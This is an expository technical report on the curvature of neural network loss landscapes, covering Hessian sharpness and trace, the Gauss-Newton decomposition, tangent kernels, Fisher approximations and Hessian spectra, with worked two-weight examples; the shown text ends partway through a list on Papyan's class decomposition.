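# Gradients across inputs, the Hessian and the loss landscape of trained neural networks

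## The loss landscape, its curvature and the two kinds of gradient

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function's outputs on a set of known examples are close to the right answers. A loss function measures the error on each example, for instance as half the squared difference between output and target. The training loss L(w) is the average of this measure over the training set when the weights are set to w. The loss landscape is the surface whose height above each possible setting w is L(w). This surface looks like ordinary terrain when there are two weights, but it can't be drawn for millions, so people study its slope and curvature near the settings where training ends.

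The slope is the gradient, ∇L(w), a list of partial derivatives with one entry per weight. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and gradient descent takes a small step the other way:

w_new = w − η ∇L(w)

The number η is the learning rate. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over the whole training set at each step, so in practice stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the gradients of a small random sample, called a mini-batch, and draws a new one for the next step. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) gives 32 to 512 examples as the typical size. A mini-batch gradient is the full gradient plus noise, and the noise exists only because different examples have different gradients.

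The test loss, measured on held-out examples, estimates the loss on data the network has not seen, which is the loss that matters in use. The generalisation gap is the difference between the test loss (or error) and the training loss (or error). A small gap does not by itself make a network good, since an untrained network has almost no gap. Many networks have enough weights to fit every training example exactly and bring the training loss to zero, which is called interpolation. With the cross-entropy loss usual in classification, the loss only approaches zero, but people still loosely call this interpolation. One image classifier trained by Keskar and colleagues got 99.99% of its training pictures right and 89.24% of its test pictures, so it works well despite a gap of nearly 11 percentage points. They use "generalization gap" to mean the test accuracy lost by switching to large batches,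 which was about 2 percentage points for this network.

Once a network can fit its training data exactly, many settings of its weights have zero training loss, but some of them do better on new data than others. Much of the work on curvature is done in the hope that the shape of the loss surface around these settings indicates which ones will do better.

### Two meanings of "gradient structure over inputs"

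The phrase can refer to either of two objects, and it is easy to slide from one to the other.

The input gradient is the derivative of a network's output with respect to its input, with the weights held fixed. For an image classifier, it measures how much the output changes when a pixel gets slightly brighter. A network with several outputs has one such gradient for each, and together they form the input Jacobian. *Generalization in fully-connected neural networks for time series forecasting* (Borovykh, Oosterlee and Bohté, 2019) uses the Jacobian to measure smoothness, because a little noise in the data barely changes the forecast where the Jacobian's entries are small. Alongside it, the paper uses the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, which measures input curvature.

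The per-example gradient is the derivative of one example's loss with respect to the weights, with the example held fixed. It is a vector in weight space, with one entry per weight, and each example has its own. We are interested in how the direction and length of this vector vary across inputs. A small gradient descent step that lowers the loss on one example also lowers it on another if their gradients point the same way, and raises it if they point in opposite directions.

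A close relative of the per-example gradient is the output gradient, the derivative of the network's output, not its loss, with respect to the weights. With the squared loss and a single output the two differ by a factor:

per-example gradient = (output − target) × output gradient

At interpolation the bracketed term is zero for every example, so every per-example gradient vanishes. The output gradients need not vanish, and near such a point only they still distinguish one example from another. The rest of this report discusses both the input gradient and the weight-space gradients, since much of the interest is in how far controlling one also controls the other.

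### A network with two weights

Nearly all of these quantities can be worked out by hand in a network that multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b:

f(x) = a·b·x

Give it one training example, x = 1 with target y = 1, and the squared loss with its factor of one half. The training loss is

L(a, b) = ½(ab − 1)²

*On the geometry of flat minima* (Josz, 2025) calls this function, up to that factor, the simplest neural network. At x = 1, the output's derivative is b with respect to a and a with respect to b, so the output gradient is (b, a). The input gradient, which is the derivative of f with respect to x, is ab. The per-example gradient is (ab − 1)·(b, a).

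A second example shows how different the two kinds of gradient are. Suppose a = b = ½, so that ab = ¼, and add the input x = −1, again with target 1. The per-example gradients are −¾·(½, ½) for x = 1 and +1¼·(½, ½) for x = −1, which point in opposite directions. A descent step on x = 1 therefore raises ab, while a step on x = −1 lowers it. The two examples conflict because no straight line through the origin passes through both targets. The input gradient is ¼ at both inputs, so it does not show this conflict.

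Without the extra example, the loss is zero along both branches of the hyperbola ab = 1, so the minima form two long curved valleys rather than isolated points. Every point in these valleys computes the same function, f(x) = x, and so has the same input gradient, 1. But the length of the output gradient, √(a² + b²), varies along each valley, from about 1.4 at (1, 1) to about 10 at (10, 0.1).

### The Hessian

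Near a point w, for a small displacement δ of the weights, a second-order Taylor expansion gives

L(w + δ) ≈ L(w) + ∇L(w)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, with one row and one column per weight. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the first-order term drops out and the Hessian alone determines how fast the loss rises in each direction. An eigenvector of H is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, Hv = λv, and the scaling factor λ is its eigenvalue. To second order, moving a distance t from a minimum along an eigenvector of length 1 raises the loss by ½λt², so the loss rises steeply when λ is large and doesn't change when λ is zero.

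Unless stated otherwise, sharpness means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. The Hessian trace is the sum of all the eigenvalues, or equivalently of the diagonal entries. If independent random noise of variance σ² is added to every weight at a minimum, the loss rises on average by about ½σ² times the trace. The trace therefore describes curvature in a typical direction, whereas sharpness describes it in the worst direction. The worst direction matters for training because gradient descent with learning rate η cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η. Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) give this condition as their reason for defining sharpness by the largest eigenvalue in *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks*.

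For the two-weight network the second derivatives are b² (twice in a), a² (twice in b) and 2ab − 1 (once in each). In the valley, where ab = 1, the last of these equals 1 and the Hessian is

H = [ b²  1 ; 1  a² ]

The Hessian's eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The eigenvector for 0 is (a, −b), which runs along the valley floor. The eigenvector for a² + b² is (b, a), which points straight up the wall. This vector is also the output gradient, and its squared length is the eigenvalue. The sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1), so a step of 0.01 up the wall raises the loss by 0.0001 at the first point and 0.005 at the second. Sharpness and trace are equal in this example because only one eigenvalue is non-zero, which is not typical.

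Mulayoff and Michaeli analysed the same network without the factor ½, so their eigenvalues are twice these. They showed that each connected valley contains exactly one flattest point, where the weights are equal in size, here (1, 1) or (−1, −1). They also found that a popular way to compare two minima, plotting the loss along the straight line between them, can mislead. Along the line from (1, 1) to (10, 0.1), the curvature is about 0.8 at both ends, so the two minima would look equally flat even though the second is fifty times sharper. In their two-layer case, the same happens between the flattest minimum and any sharper one on the same branch.

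Networks with more than two weights have such valleys too. Mulayoff and Michaeli proved that in a purely linear network of m layers, each a d × d matrix, at most d² independent directions lead uphill from a global minimum. The network has m·d² weights, so with four layers at least three quarters of the directions are flat. For nonlinear networks with many more weights than the data require, Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, likewise describe the global minima as typically forming connected surfaces. The Hessian's size grows with the square of the number of weights. In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained language models including one with 170 million weights, whose Hessian has about 29 quadrillion entries. Instead of writing it out, they extract the top few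 eigenvalues with the Lanczos algorithm, which needs only products of the matrix with vectors.

### Where the flat minimum came from

The idea that flatness might matter is older than deep learning and comes from data compression. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp imagined a sender who transmits a set of correct answers to someone who has only the inputs, by sending a network's weights and then its remaining errors. By the principle of minimum description length, the best model is the one that makes the whole message shortest, and a weight that tolerates imprecision takes fewer bits to send. The following year, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber expressed this idea geometrically in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*. A sharp minimum needs precise weights, whereas many weights at a flat one can be rounded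 coarsely, saving one bit for each doubling of the tolerance. Their algorithm searched for the largest box in weight space within which the error stayed tolerable, and on a small noisy classification problem it had lower test error than ordinary training in all ten comparisons. Their later article, *Flat Minima* (1997), describes such a minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error remains approximately ...". Interest revived when networks with millions of weights turned out to predict well despite their size. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) lists broad minima as one of several likely explanations. The paper that did most to revive the idea, by Keskar and colleagues, reported that training with large batches ended in sharper minima and gave worse test accuracy.

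### What people mean by sharpness

The founding papers never gave a completely formal definition of flatness, as *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) points out, and the literature has not agreed on one since. Papers therefore use "sharpness" for quite different quantities. Zhou and colleagues use the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and include a table of terms to prevent misunderstanding. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) uses the Hessian trace. Keskar and colleagues search a small box around the minimum for the highest loss they can find, and report the rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the centre. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Muon* (2026) also looks for the worst nearby loss, but compares two definitions of "nearby". One is a ball around the whole list of weights, and the other limits how strongly the change to each weight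 matrix can stretch a vector. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) uses four measures, because they can differ substantially in what they explain: the trace and the largest eigenvalue of a Hessian adjusted for the size of the weights, and a version of each that uses perturbations of finite size.

These choices can reverse a verdict. The two-weight network is already enough to separate the box of Hochreiter and Schmidhuber from the largest eigenvalue. Around (10, 0.1) the box of tolerable error is ten times wider in a than it is around (1, 1), and ten times narrower in b. Its volume is the same, so by their count of bits the two minima are equally flat, while their sharpness differs by a factor of fifty. (Rescaling a up and b down by the same factor is the simplest case of a general difficulty for such measures.)

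The minima that are flattest by largest Hessian eigenvalue can also differ from those that are flattest by trace. Kamber and Parhi (2025), in *Sharpness of Minima in Deep Matrix Factorization*, consider a network of two 3 × 3 weight matrices whose product must equal a diagonal matrix with entries 11, 2 and 1. One solution splits the 11 evenly, as √11 times √11, but splits the 2 as ⅔ times 3. The largest eigenvalue of its Hessian is 44, the lowest possible, so it is a flattest minimum by that measure. But its trace is about 201, compared with 168 for the solution that splits all three entries evenly. The largest eigenvalue here depends only on how the 11 is split, but the trace depends on how all three entries are split.

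In some cases, no measure built on the Hessian can distinguish flatter minima from sharper ones. Josz gives the function x₂² + x₁²x₂⁴, which is zero all along the line x₂ = 0 and has the same Hessian, with largest eigenvalue 2, at every point of that line. The fourth-order term makes the walls steeper further from the origin, so the origin is the flattest point on the line, and gradient descent with slowly shrinking steps converges to it.

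## How the gradients of single examples make up the Hessian

At a minimum of the two-weight network's loss, the Hessian has only one non-zero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector is the output gradient, and its value is that gradient's squared length. A similar result holds for any network that fits its training data, and differentiating the loss twice shows why.

### The Gauss-Newton decomposition

Take a network with a single output, trained with the squared loss on n examples. For example i, write fᵢ for the output, yᵢ for the target, rᵢ = fᵢ − yᵢ for the residual and gᵢ for the output gradient. The training loss is the average of ½rᵢ². The weights affect it only through the outputs, so the chain rule gives

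∇L = (1/n) Σ rᵢgᵢ

Both rᵢ and gᵢ change with the weights. The derivative of rᵢ is gᵢ, because the target is fixed. The derivative of gᵢ is ∇²fᵢ, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. By the product rule, differentiating again produces two terms:

H = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + (1/n) Σ rᵢ∇²fᵢ

The first term is the Gauss-Newton matrix. In each gᵢgᵢᵀ, the entry for a pair of weights is the product of the two corresponding entries of gᵢ. The curvature of gᵢgᵢᵀ along a unit direction v is (gᵢ·v)², which is never negative. The second term can have positive or negative curvature, so any negative curvature in the loss comes from it.

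With several outputs and a general loss, the first term becomes (1/n) Σ JᵢᵀAᵢJᵢ. Each row of Jᵢ is the gradient of one output on example i, and Aᵢ holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. In the second term, the derivative of the loss with respect to each output replaces the residual. For the squared loss, Aᵢ is the identity matrix, so it doesn't appear above.

The second term can be large enough to reverse the sign of the curvature given by the Gauss-Newton matrix. In the two-weight network with the example x = 1, y = 1, the output is ab, so ∇²f has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. At a = b = ½ the residual is −¾. The Gauss-Newton matrix then has eigenvalue ½ along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The second term has eigenvalues −¾ and ¾ along the same two directions, so the full Hessian has eigenvalues −¼ and ¾. The loss therefore curves downwards along (1,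 1), even though the Gauss-Newton matrix has upward curvature there, and its strongest curvature is along (1, −1), where the Gauss-Newton matrix has none.

### When the second term matters

The second term is zero if every residual is zero, as at interpolation, or if the outputs are linear in the weights, as in linear regression. For cases in between, *Stochastic and Noisy Oracles in Smooth Continuous Optimization* (2026) gives a bound for least squares. When the loss is an average, the Hessian and the Gauss-Newton matrix differ by at most the mean absolute residual times the largest curvature of any output with respect to the weights. In the two-weight network, this curvature is 1 and the difference is exactly |ab − 1|.

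The activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its summed inputs, also matters. ReLU, a common choice, passes positive values through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the output of a ReLU network is linear in the weights of any one layer, so the second term can be nonzero only for pairs of weights in different layers. *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026) derives this for a network with two layers of weights. In its measurements, the largest eigenvalues of the two matrices stayed close to each other for most of training after the first 100 updates.

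The Gauss-Newton matrix is usually a good guide to sharpness late in training, but that doesn't mean the Hessian's second term can safely be ignored. Dauphin, Agarwala and Mobahi (2024) point out in *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* that the Gauss-Newton matrix is the exact Hessian you would get by replacing the network with its linear approximation around the current weights. All the information about how the output gradients change is in the second term.

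Dauphin and colleagues tested its influence with gradient penalties, which add a multiple of the gradient's length to the loss. The update for such a penalty includes the Hessian multiplied by the gradient, so it depends on the activation function's second derivative. Without a penalty, image classifiers with ReLU and with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, both reached 76.8% accuracy on ImageNet. As the penalty grew, accuracy rose for GELU and fell for ReLU, whose second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where software also sets it to zero. The researchers then changed only the second derivative that the software used, leaving the outputs and first derivatives alone. They gave ReLU a smooth bump around the kink and set GELU's second derivative to zero. The altered ReLU nearly matched ordinary GELU, and the altered GELU did about as badly as ordinary ReLU, which is good evidence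 that the second derivative caused the difference.

In another experiment, Dauphin and colleagues penalised the trace of the Gauss-Newton matrix alone, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 1.6%. Accuracy improved little when they penalised the trace of the full Hessian, or when they added random noise to the weights, which to second order amounts to the same penalty. These results concern training methods that explicitly use second derivatives. Dauphin and colleagues accept that the second term contributes little to the largest eigenvalues, and the results are compatible with that.

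Leaving the term out can even help. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature in each direction, so it steps uphill where the curvature is negative. The Gauss-Newton matrix has no negative curvature when the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are. *Error whitening* (2026) notes that descent with the Gauss-Newton matrix has repeatedly outperformed Newton's method, and argues for treating the matrix as a tool in its own right instead of an approximation of the Hessian.

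### The tangent kernel

For the squared loss at interpolation, the Hessian is simply

H = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

The trace of gᵢgᵢᵀ is the squared length of gᵢ, so where the residuals are zero, the Hessian trace is the mean squared length of the output gradients. For a linear network with two layers of weights, this also holds where the residuals are not zero, because no weight multiplies itself in the output and the second term therefore has only zeros on its diagonal. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* uses this formula. If each layer is a single weight, a and b, and the inputs have a mean square of 1, the trace is a² + b².

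The eigenvalues take one more step. Stack the output gradients as the n rows of a matrix G, so that H = GᵀG/n. The tangent kernel is the n × n table K = GGᵀ, whose entry for inputs i and j is the inner product gᵢ·gⱼ. If u is an eigenvector of K with a non-zero eigenvalue κ, then

H(Gᵀu) = Gᵀ(GGᵀu)/n = (κ/n) Gᵀu

So Gᵀu, a weighted sum of output gradients, is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue κ/n. The same argument works in reverse, so the non-zero eigenvalues of the Hessian are exactly those of the tangent kernel divided by n. The Hessian therefore has at most n non-zero eigenvalues, however many weights there are. With a thousand examples, these eigenvalues can be computed from a kernel with only a million entries instead of from the far larger Hessian.

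### Two inputs

Suppose there are two inputs, whose output gradients both have squared length s and meet at an angle with cosine c. The tangent kernel is

K = s [ 1  c ; c  1 ]

Its eigenvalues are s(1 + c) and s(1 − c), so the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues are s(1 + c)/2 and s(1 − c)/2, with eigenvectors g₁ + g₂ and g₁ − g₂. The Hessian's eigenvalues add up to s. Both are s/2 if the gradients are orthogonal, while one is s and the other is zero if the gradients are parallel. So for a given trace, sharpness is higher the more the inputs' gradients share a direction in weight space.

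Changing the sign of c swaps the two eigenvalues and leaves the spectrum the same. With s = 1, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1 whether c is 0.8 or −0.8. In the first case, a weight change that raises one output tends to raise the other, and in the second it tends to lower the other. The Hessian shows that the two gradients lie along similar lines but not whether they point the same way, because replacing gᵢ with −gᵢ leaves gᵢgᵢᵀ unchanged.

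In the network with two weights, the output gradients on the inputs 1 and −1 are (b, a) and (−b, −a), so c = −1, which is an extreme case. If both targets are 1, the examples conflict, as the previous section showed. If the target for −1 is −1 instead, the examples agree perfectly, since f(x) = x fits both and their per-example gradients are identical. The Gauss-Newton matrix is the same in both cases because, for the squared loss, it doesn't depend on the targets.

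With three or more inputs, the eigenvalues do depend partly on the signs of the inner products between output gradients. Three output gradients at 60° to one another give the eigenvalues 2s/3, s/6 and s/6, while three at 120° give s/2, s/2 and 0. But reversing any single gradient still leaves the eigenvalues unchanged, so three inputs whose gradients all agree give the same eigenvalues as two that agree and a third that opposes them.

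### Flat directions

At interpolation, the curvature along a unit direction v is

vᵀHv = (1/n) Σ (gᵢ·v)²

A sum of squares is zero only when every square is zero, so a direction is flat, to second order, exactly when it is orthogonal to every output gradient. Moving the weights in such a direction leaves all the training outputs unchanged to first order. With 1,000 weights and 100 linearly independent output gradients, the flat directions span 900 dimensions. If the 100 gradients span only 60 dimensions, because some are combinations of others, the flat directions span 940.

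*Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, a forum post from 2022, calls output gradients "behavioral gradients" and proposes a reason they might be linearly dependent. Suppose that k inputs produce identical activations at some layer. The network's later computation is then the same for all of them, so their output gradients can differ only in the entries for weights before that layer. If there are fewer than k − 1 of these earlier weights, the gradients must be linearly dependent. Even if there are more, the identical activations make dependence more likely, and ReLU units strengthen the effect because a unit that is off passes no gradient back. The post concludes that networks that discard information early end up in flatter basins.

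The algebra is right, though commenters pointed out that the simple formula needs the squared loss and that the central result is a standard fact of differential geometry. They also questioned the name, because dependent gradients may only mean that some of the data are redundant, and it isn't clear that dependence has to come from discarded information. The larger hope was that the number of flat directions would predict which solution training finds, but the post's early experiments didn't support it. The number was not very predictive in networks with about 20 weights trained on 4 data points. In further tests on very small datasets, training found solutions with extra flat directions less often as the number of surplus weights grew.

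A later forum post, *Why I stopped being into basin broadness*, uses the decomposition to argue that the Hessian is the wrong thing to study. It calls the derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs "obviously boring", since they mostly measure how far the outputs are from their targets. It argues that the matrix of output gradients is what matters for generalisation, and that this matrix can be studied directly, for instance through the tangent kernel. It takes no strong position on the remaining term. The two-input example supports this argument, because the sign of c can be recovered from the kernel but not from the Hessian.

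One reply to that post comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that deals with degenerate minima. Like Josz's example, it concerns differences in flatness that second derivatives don't capture. The functions w⁴ and w⁶ both have a second derivative of zero at their minimum, but the interval in which the function stays below 0.0001 is 0.2 wide for w⁴ and about 0.43 wide for w⁶. The theory measures how fast the volume of the low-loss region shrinks as the loss threshold goes to zero, and this rate differs between the two functions.

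Zero curvature is thus a local property, and following a flat direction for any distance takes care. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) followed such directions in trained networks. They replaced the usual loss with the squared difference between the altered network's outputs and the original's. The two networks are identical at the starting point, so this difference is zero and the Hessian is exactly the Gauss-Newton matrix, even if the original network never fitted its labels. Their method takes a small step in a nearly flat direction, uses a few gradient steps to restore the original outputs, and recomputes the flat directions when those gradient steps no longer work well.

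They applied it to small recurrent networks that have to remember three binary values. The original networks stored the eight possible memories as eight fixed points, internal states that do not change when there is no input. After a long walk with no particular target, those fixed points had disappeared, and the memories were stored as eight regions within which the internal state kept drifting. The task loss stayed below 0.01 throughout. But when Huang and colleagues steered the walk towards different internal workings, some of the resulting networks were less robust to disturbances of the internal state, or lost their memories over longer waits. A direction that is flat for one set of inputs may not be flat for another, because different inputs can have different output gradients.

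### Cross-entropy

A classifier usually has one output zₖ per class, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities, pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The cross-entropy loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Its second derivatives with respect to the outputs form the matrix A = diag(p) − ppᵀ. Write gₖ for the gradient of output k and ḡ for the average of these gradients weighted by the probabilities. One example then contributes

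JᵀAJ = Σₖ pₖ (gₖ − ḡ)(gₖ − ḡ)ᵀ

to the sum in the Gauss-Newton matrix. This is the spread of the class gradients around their average, and it is zero when the network is certain of one class.

With two classes, an example's contribution to the curvature simplifies to p(1 − p)ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the difference between the two outputs and p is the probability of the correct class. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the network gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when p = 0.99. Examples that the network classifies confidently therefore contribute little unless their gradients are very large, and examples with p near 0.5 contribute most.

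The residual for such an example has size 1 − p, which shrinks at the same rate as p(1 − p) as p approaches 1. With the squared loss, small residuals make the second term of the Hessian small compared with the first. With cross-entropy, both terms shrink together, so a small training loss alone doesn't justify dropping the second. Their relative size depends on how curved the outputs are compared with the squared length of their gradients.

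### The Fisher matrix and its imitations

Researchers often replace the Hessian with a matrix built from per-example gradients of the loss, which are easier to compute. Several such matrices have confusingly similar names.

The Fisher matrix is the average of the gradient's outer product with itself, ∇ℓ∇ℓᵀ, over the training inputs, with labels drawn from the network's predicted probabilities. *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) explains that the Fisher matrix equals the Gauss-Newton matrix for the squared loss and for cross-entropy. For these losses, it therefore approximates the Hessian whenever the Gauss-Newton matrix does.

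The empirical Fisher uses the actual training labels instead. Statisticians sometimes use the same name for what this report calls the Fisher matrix. For the squared loss, the empirical Fisher is (1/n) Σ rᵢ²gᵢgᵢᵀ, which goes to zero at interpolation while the Hessian does not. The gradient covariance is the empirical Fisher minus the outer product of the average gradient with itself, so the two are equal wherever the average gradient is zero. The covariance divided by the batch size describes the noise in mini-batch gradients.

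With two classes, all that differs between the Fisher and the empirical Fisher is the weight on ggᵀ for each example:

| Probability of the correct class, p | Weight in the Fisher matrix, p(1 − p) | Weight in the empirical Fisher, (1 − p)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

If a network gives one class a probability of 0.9 on many similar examples, and that class is correct for 90% of them, the average weight in the empirical Fisher is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, the same as in the Fisher matrix. So the two matrices agree when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies of the labels. Kunstner and colleagues state the conditions for this as a model that can represent the true distribution and enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find it. A network that fits every training label doesn't meet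 these conditions, because it is right on 100% of the training examples but gives their labels probabilities below 1.

*The Anisotropic Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018) argued that the gradient covariance approximately equals the Hessian near the true parameters. Li, Gu and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets*, using ReLU networks on synthetic data and two standard image collections, all with ten classes. The ten leading eigenvectors of the Hessian and of the empirical Fisher spanned almost the same space throughout training, but the eigenvalues differed. On easy data, those of the empirical Fisher fell almost to zero as training converged, and on harder data they ended at least ten times smaller than the Hessian's.

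Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues (2019), in *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization*, shrank images to 7 × 7 pixels to compute all the matrices exactly. Soon after the start of training, the Fisher matrix and the Hessian were close in both size and direction. The empirical Fisher pointed the same way but was larger than both, whereas Li and colleagues found it smaller than the Hessian. Judging from the table, both results are possible because confident mistakes inflate the empirical Fisher and well-fitted examples shrink it. Its size therefore depends on how well the network does on the examples used to measure it.

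Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, point out that no fixed constant could relate the covariance to the Hessian, because doubling the loss function doubles the Hessian but quadruples the covariance. They argue that the covariance follows the average of the squared Hessians of single examples, while the full Hessian is the average of the unsquared ones. Within single layers of trained networks, the gradient variance along a direction grew roughly in proportion to the curvature for the squared loss. For cross-entropy it grew faster, as the curvature raised to a power of up to about 1.4.

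The empirical Fisher therefore identifies the steep directions fairly well but estimates their steepness poorly. Kunstner and colleagues still found it in wide use, including in studies of curvature and in other researchers' versions of K-FAC, a compressed approximation originally built on the true Fisher matrix. People may use it more for convenience than to save computation, because drawing one label per input from the network's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate of the true Fisher matrix with the same amount of computation.

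## The Hessian spectrum, the classes and the decision boundary

The Gauss-Newton decomposition shows which gradients make up the Hessian, but not what its eigenvalues are in a trained network. Researchers have to measure these eigenvalues, which together are called the Hessian's spectrum, without constructing the full matrix.

### Measuring a spectrum without the matrix

The usual methods all rely on the Hessian-vector product Hv. This is the rate at which the gradient changes as the weights move in the direction v, so two gradients are enough to approximate it:

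Hv ≈ [∇L(w + εv) − ∇L(w − εv)] / 2ε

In the two-weight network at (1, 1), the direction v = (1, 0) gives Hv = (1, 1), the first column of the Hessian. Software can also compute Hv exactly by differentiating the single number ∇L(w)·v, a method called the Pearlmutter trick. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020) report in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size* that the computation this takes is proportional to the number of examples times the number of weights. The computation for an ordinary gradient scales the same way.

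Power iteration finds the eigenvalue of H that is largest in absolute value. It multiplies a random vector by H, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along an eigenvector by the matching eigenvalue, so the vector turns towards the top eigenvector. If the two largest eigenvalues are 10 and 5, the component along the top eigenvector doubles relative to the next one at every step, and their ratio grows by a factor of about 1,000 in ten steps. Removing the top eigenvector's contribution from the matrix and starting again gives the next eigenvector.

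The Lanczos algorithm extracts more information from the same products by using all the vectors produced along the way to build a small matrix T, which is m × m after m steps. The eigenvalues of T approximate those of H, most accurately at the two ends of the spectrum.

Stochastic Lanczos quadrature extends this to the whole spectrum. On average, a random vector has an equal share of its squared length along every eigenvector of H. If Lanczos starts from such a vector, the eigenvalues of T give positions along the spectrum, and the squared first entries of T's eigenvectors estimate the fraction of H's eigenvalues near each position. In *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019) explain how to turn these estimates into a smooth curve by replacing each position with a narrow bell curve and averaging over a few random starting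 vectors. Yao, Gholami and colleagues (2019) implemented the same procedure in the software tool *PyHessian*.

These curves show where most eigenvalues lie, but rare ones are hard to see. In a network with 28 million weights, a single large eigenvalue makes up one 28-millionth of the spectrum. Researchers therefore plot the density on a logarithmic scale and often compute the top few eigenvalues separately.

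### A bulk and a few outliers

Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, measured the Hessian spectrum of VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, on several standard datasets with ten classes. The spectrum had a bulk of eigenvalues centred on zero and, "arguably", ten outliers. Sagun and colleagues had earlier seen this pattern in networks with only thousands of weights, where the number of outliers often equalled the number of classes.

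We should expect this many eigenvalues at zero. With ten classes, each example contributes at most nine independent directions to the Gauss-Newton matrix, because its ten probabilities must add up to 1. So 50,000 training images produce at most 450,000 non-zero eigenvalues, less than 2% of the 28 million. Even though Papyan trained for hundreds of passes through the data and picked the initial learning rate from 100 candidates, the Hessian also had some negative eigenvalues, which must come from its second term.

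Papyan then took the Hessian of a VGG11 trained on handwritten digits and removed each of its two terms in turn. The outliers disappeared without the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the bulk shrank considerably without the second term. This supports the view that the second term contributes little to the largest eigenvalues, but also means that the bulk isn't simply a collection of weaker output gradients. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018), Papyan had found that the Gauss-Newton matrix's own bulk was much smaller than the Hessian's when the loss was computed on the training data, but comparable to it when the loss was computed on the test data.

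### Why the outliers follow the classes

In *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, Fort and Ganguli (2019) compared the gradients of a classifier's logits, its raw outputs before the softmax, on different inputs. Gradients of the same logit pointed in similar directions whatever the class of the input, and were slightly more similar when the input belonged to that logit's class. Gradients of different logits were almost orthogonal. They found this in fully connected and convolutional networks, with ReLU and another activation function, before and after training.

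Part of the pattern follows from the architecture. Logit k is the inner product of the last hidden layer's activations h with row k of the final weight matrix. The gradient of logit k with respect to that matrix is therefore h in row k and zero elsewhere. For these weights, gradients of different logits are orthogonal, and the gradients of one logit on two inputs with activations h and h′ have inner product h·h′, which is never negative after a ReLU.

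Fort and Ganguli turned their observation into a random model. They wrote each output gradient as cₖ, an average for logit k, plus noise that differs from one example to the next. They dropped the Hessian's second term and treated the averages, the noise and the logits as independent random numbers. For cross-entropy, the Hessian then becomes

H ≈ Σₖₗ Pₖₗ cₖcₗᵀ + noise term

where P is the average over the examples of diag(p) − ppᵀ. The sum involves only as many directions as there are classes, while the noise term is spread over many. If the sum is large enough compared with the noise, its eigenvalues stand clear of the bulk. If the noise grows, the bulk swallows them.

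With 10 classes, 300 examples and 1,000 weights, the model produced a bulk and nine outliers. There are nine because every row of P adds up to zero, so P has rank at most nine. Fort and Ganguli state that a tenth outlier appears if the cₖ have different lengths, but they don't show the result. The sum has rank at most nine whatever the lengths are, so it can't produce this outlier.

The same model reproduces a rise and fall of the largest eigenvalue during training. In real networks, Fort and Ganguli found that the output gradients grow longer, which raises the curvature. Meanwhile the predictions become more confident, which shrinks P and lowers the curvature. In the model, the second effect eventually outweighs the first. The model shows that clustered gradients are enough to produce outliers. But because it treats gradients and probabilities as independent, it leaves out the possibility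 that uncertain examples have unusual gradients.

Papyan's analysis makes no such assumption. It starts from the gradient that an example would have if its label were j, whatever its real label is. These gradients, ḡ − gⱼ in the notation of the previous section, are the ones that make up the Gauss-Newton matrix for cross-entropy. Papyan sorted them by the example's real class and the hypothetical label, and split the matrix accordingly:

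- The class part comes from the average gradient of each real class, taken over all the wrong labels.
- The cross-class part comes from the differences between wrong labels within a real class.
- The within-class part comes from the differences between examples that share both a real class and a hypothetical label.

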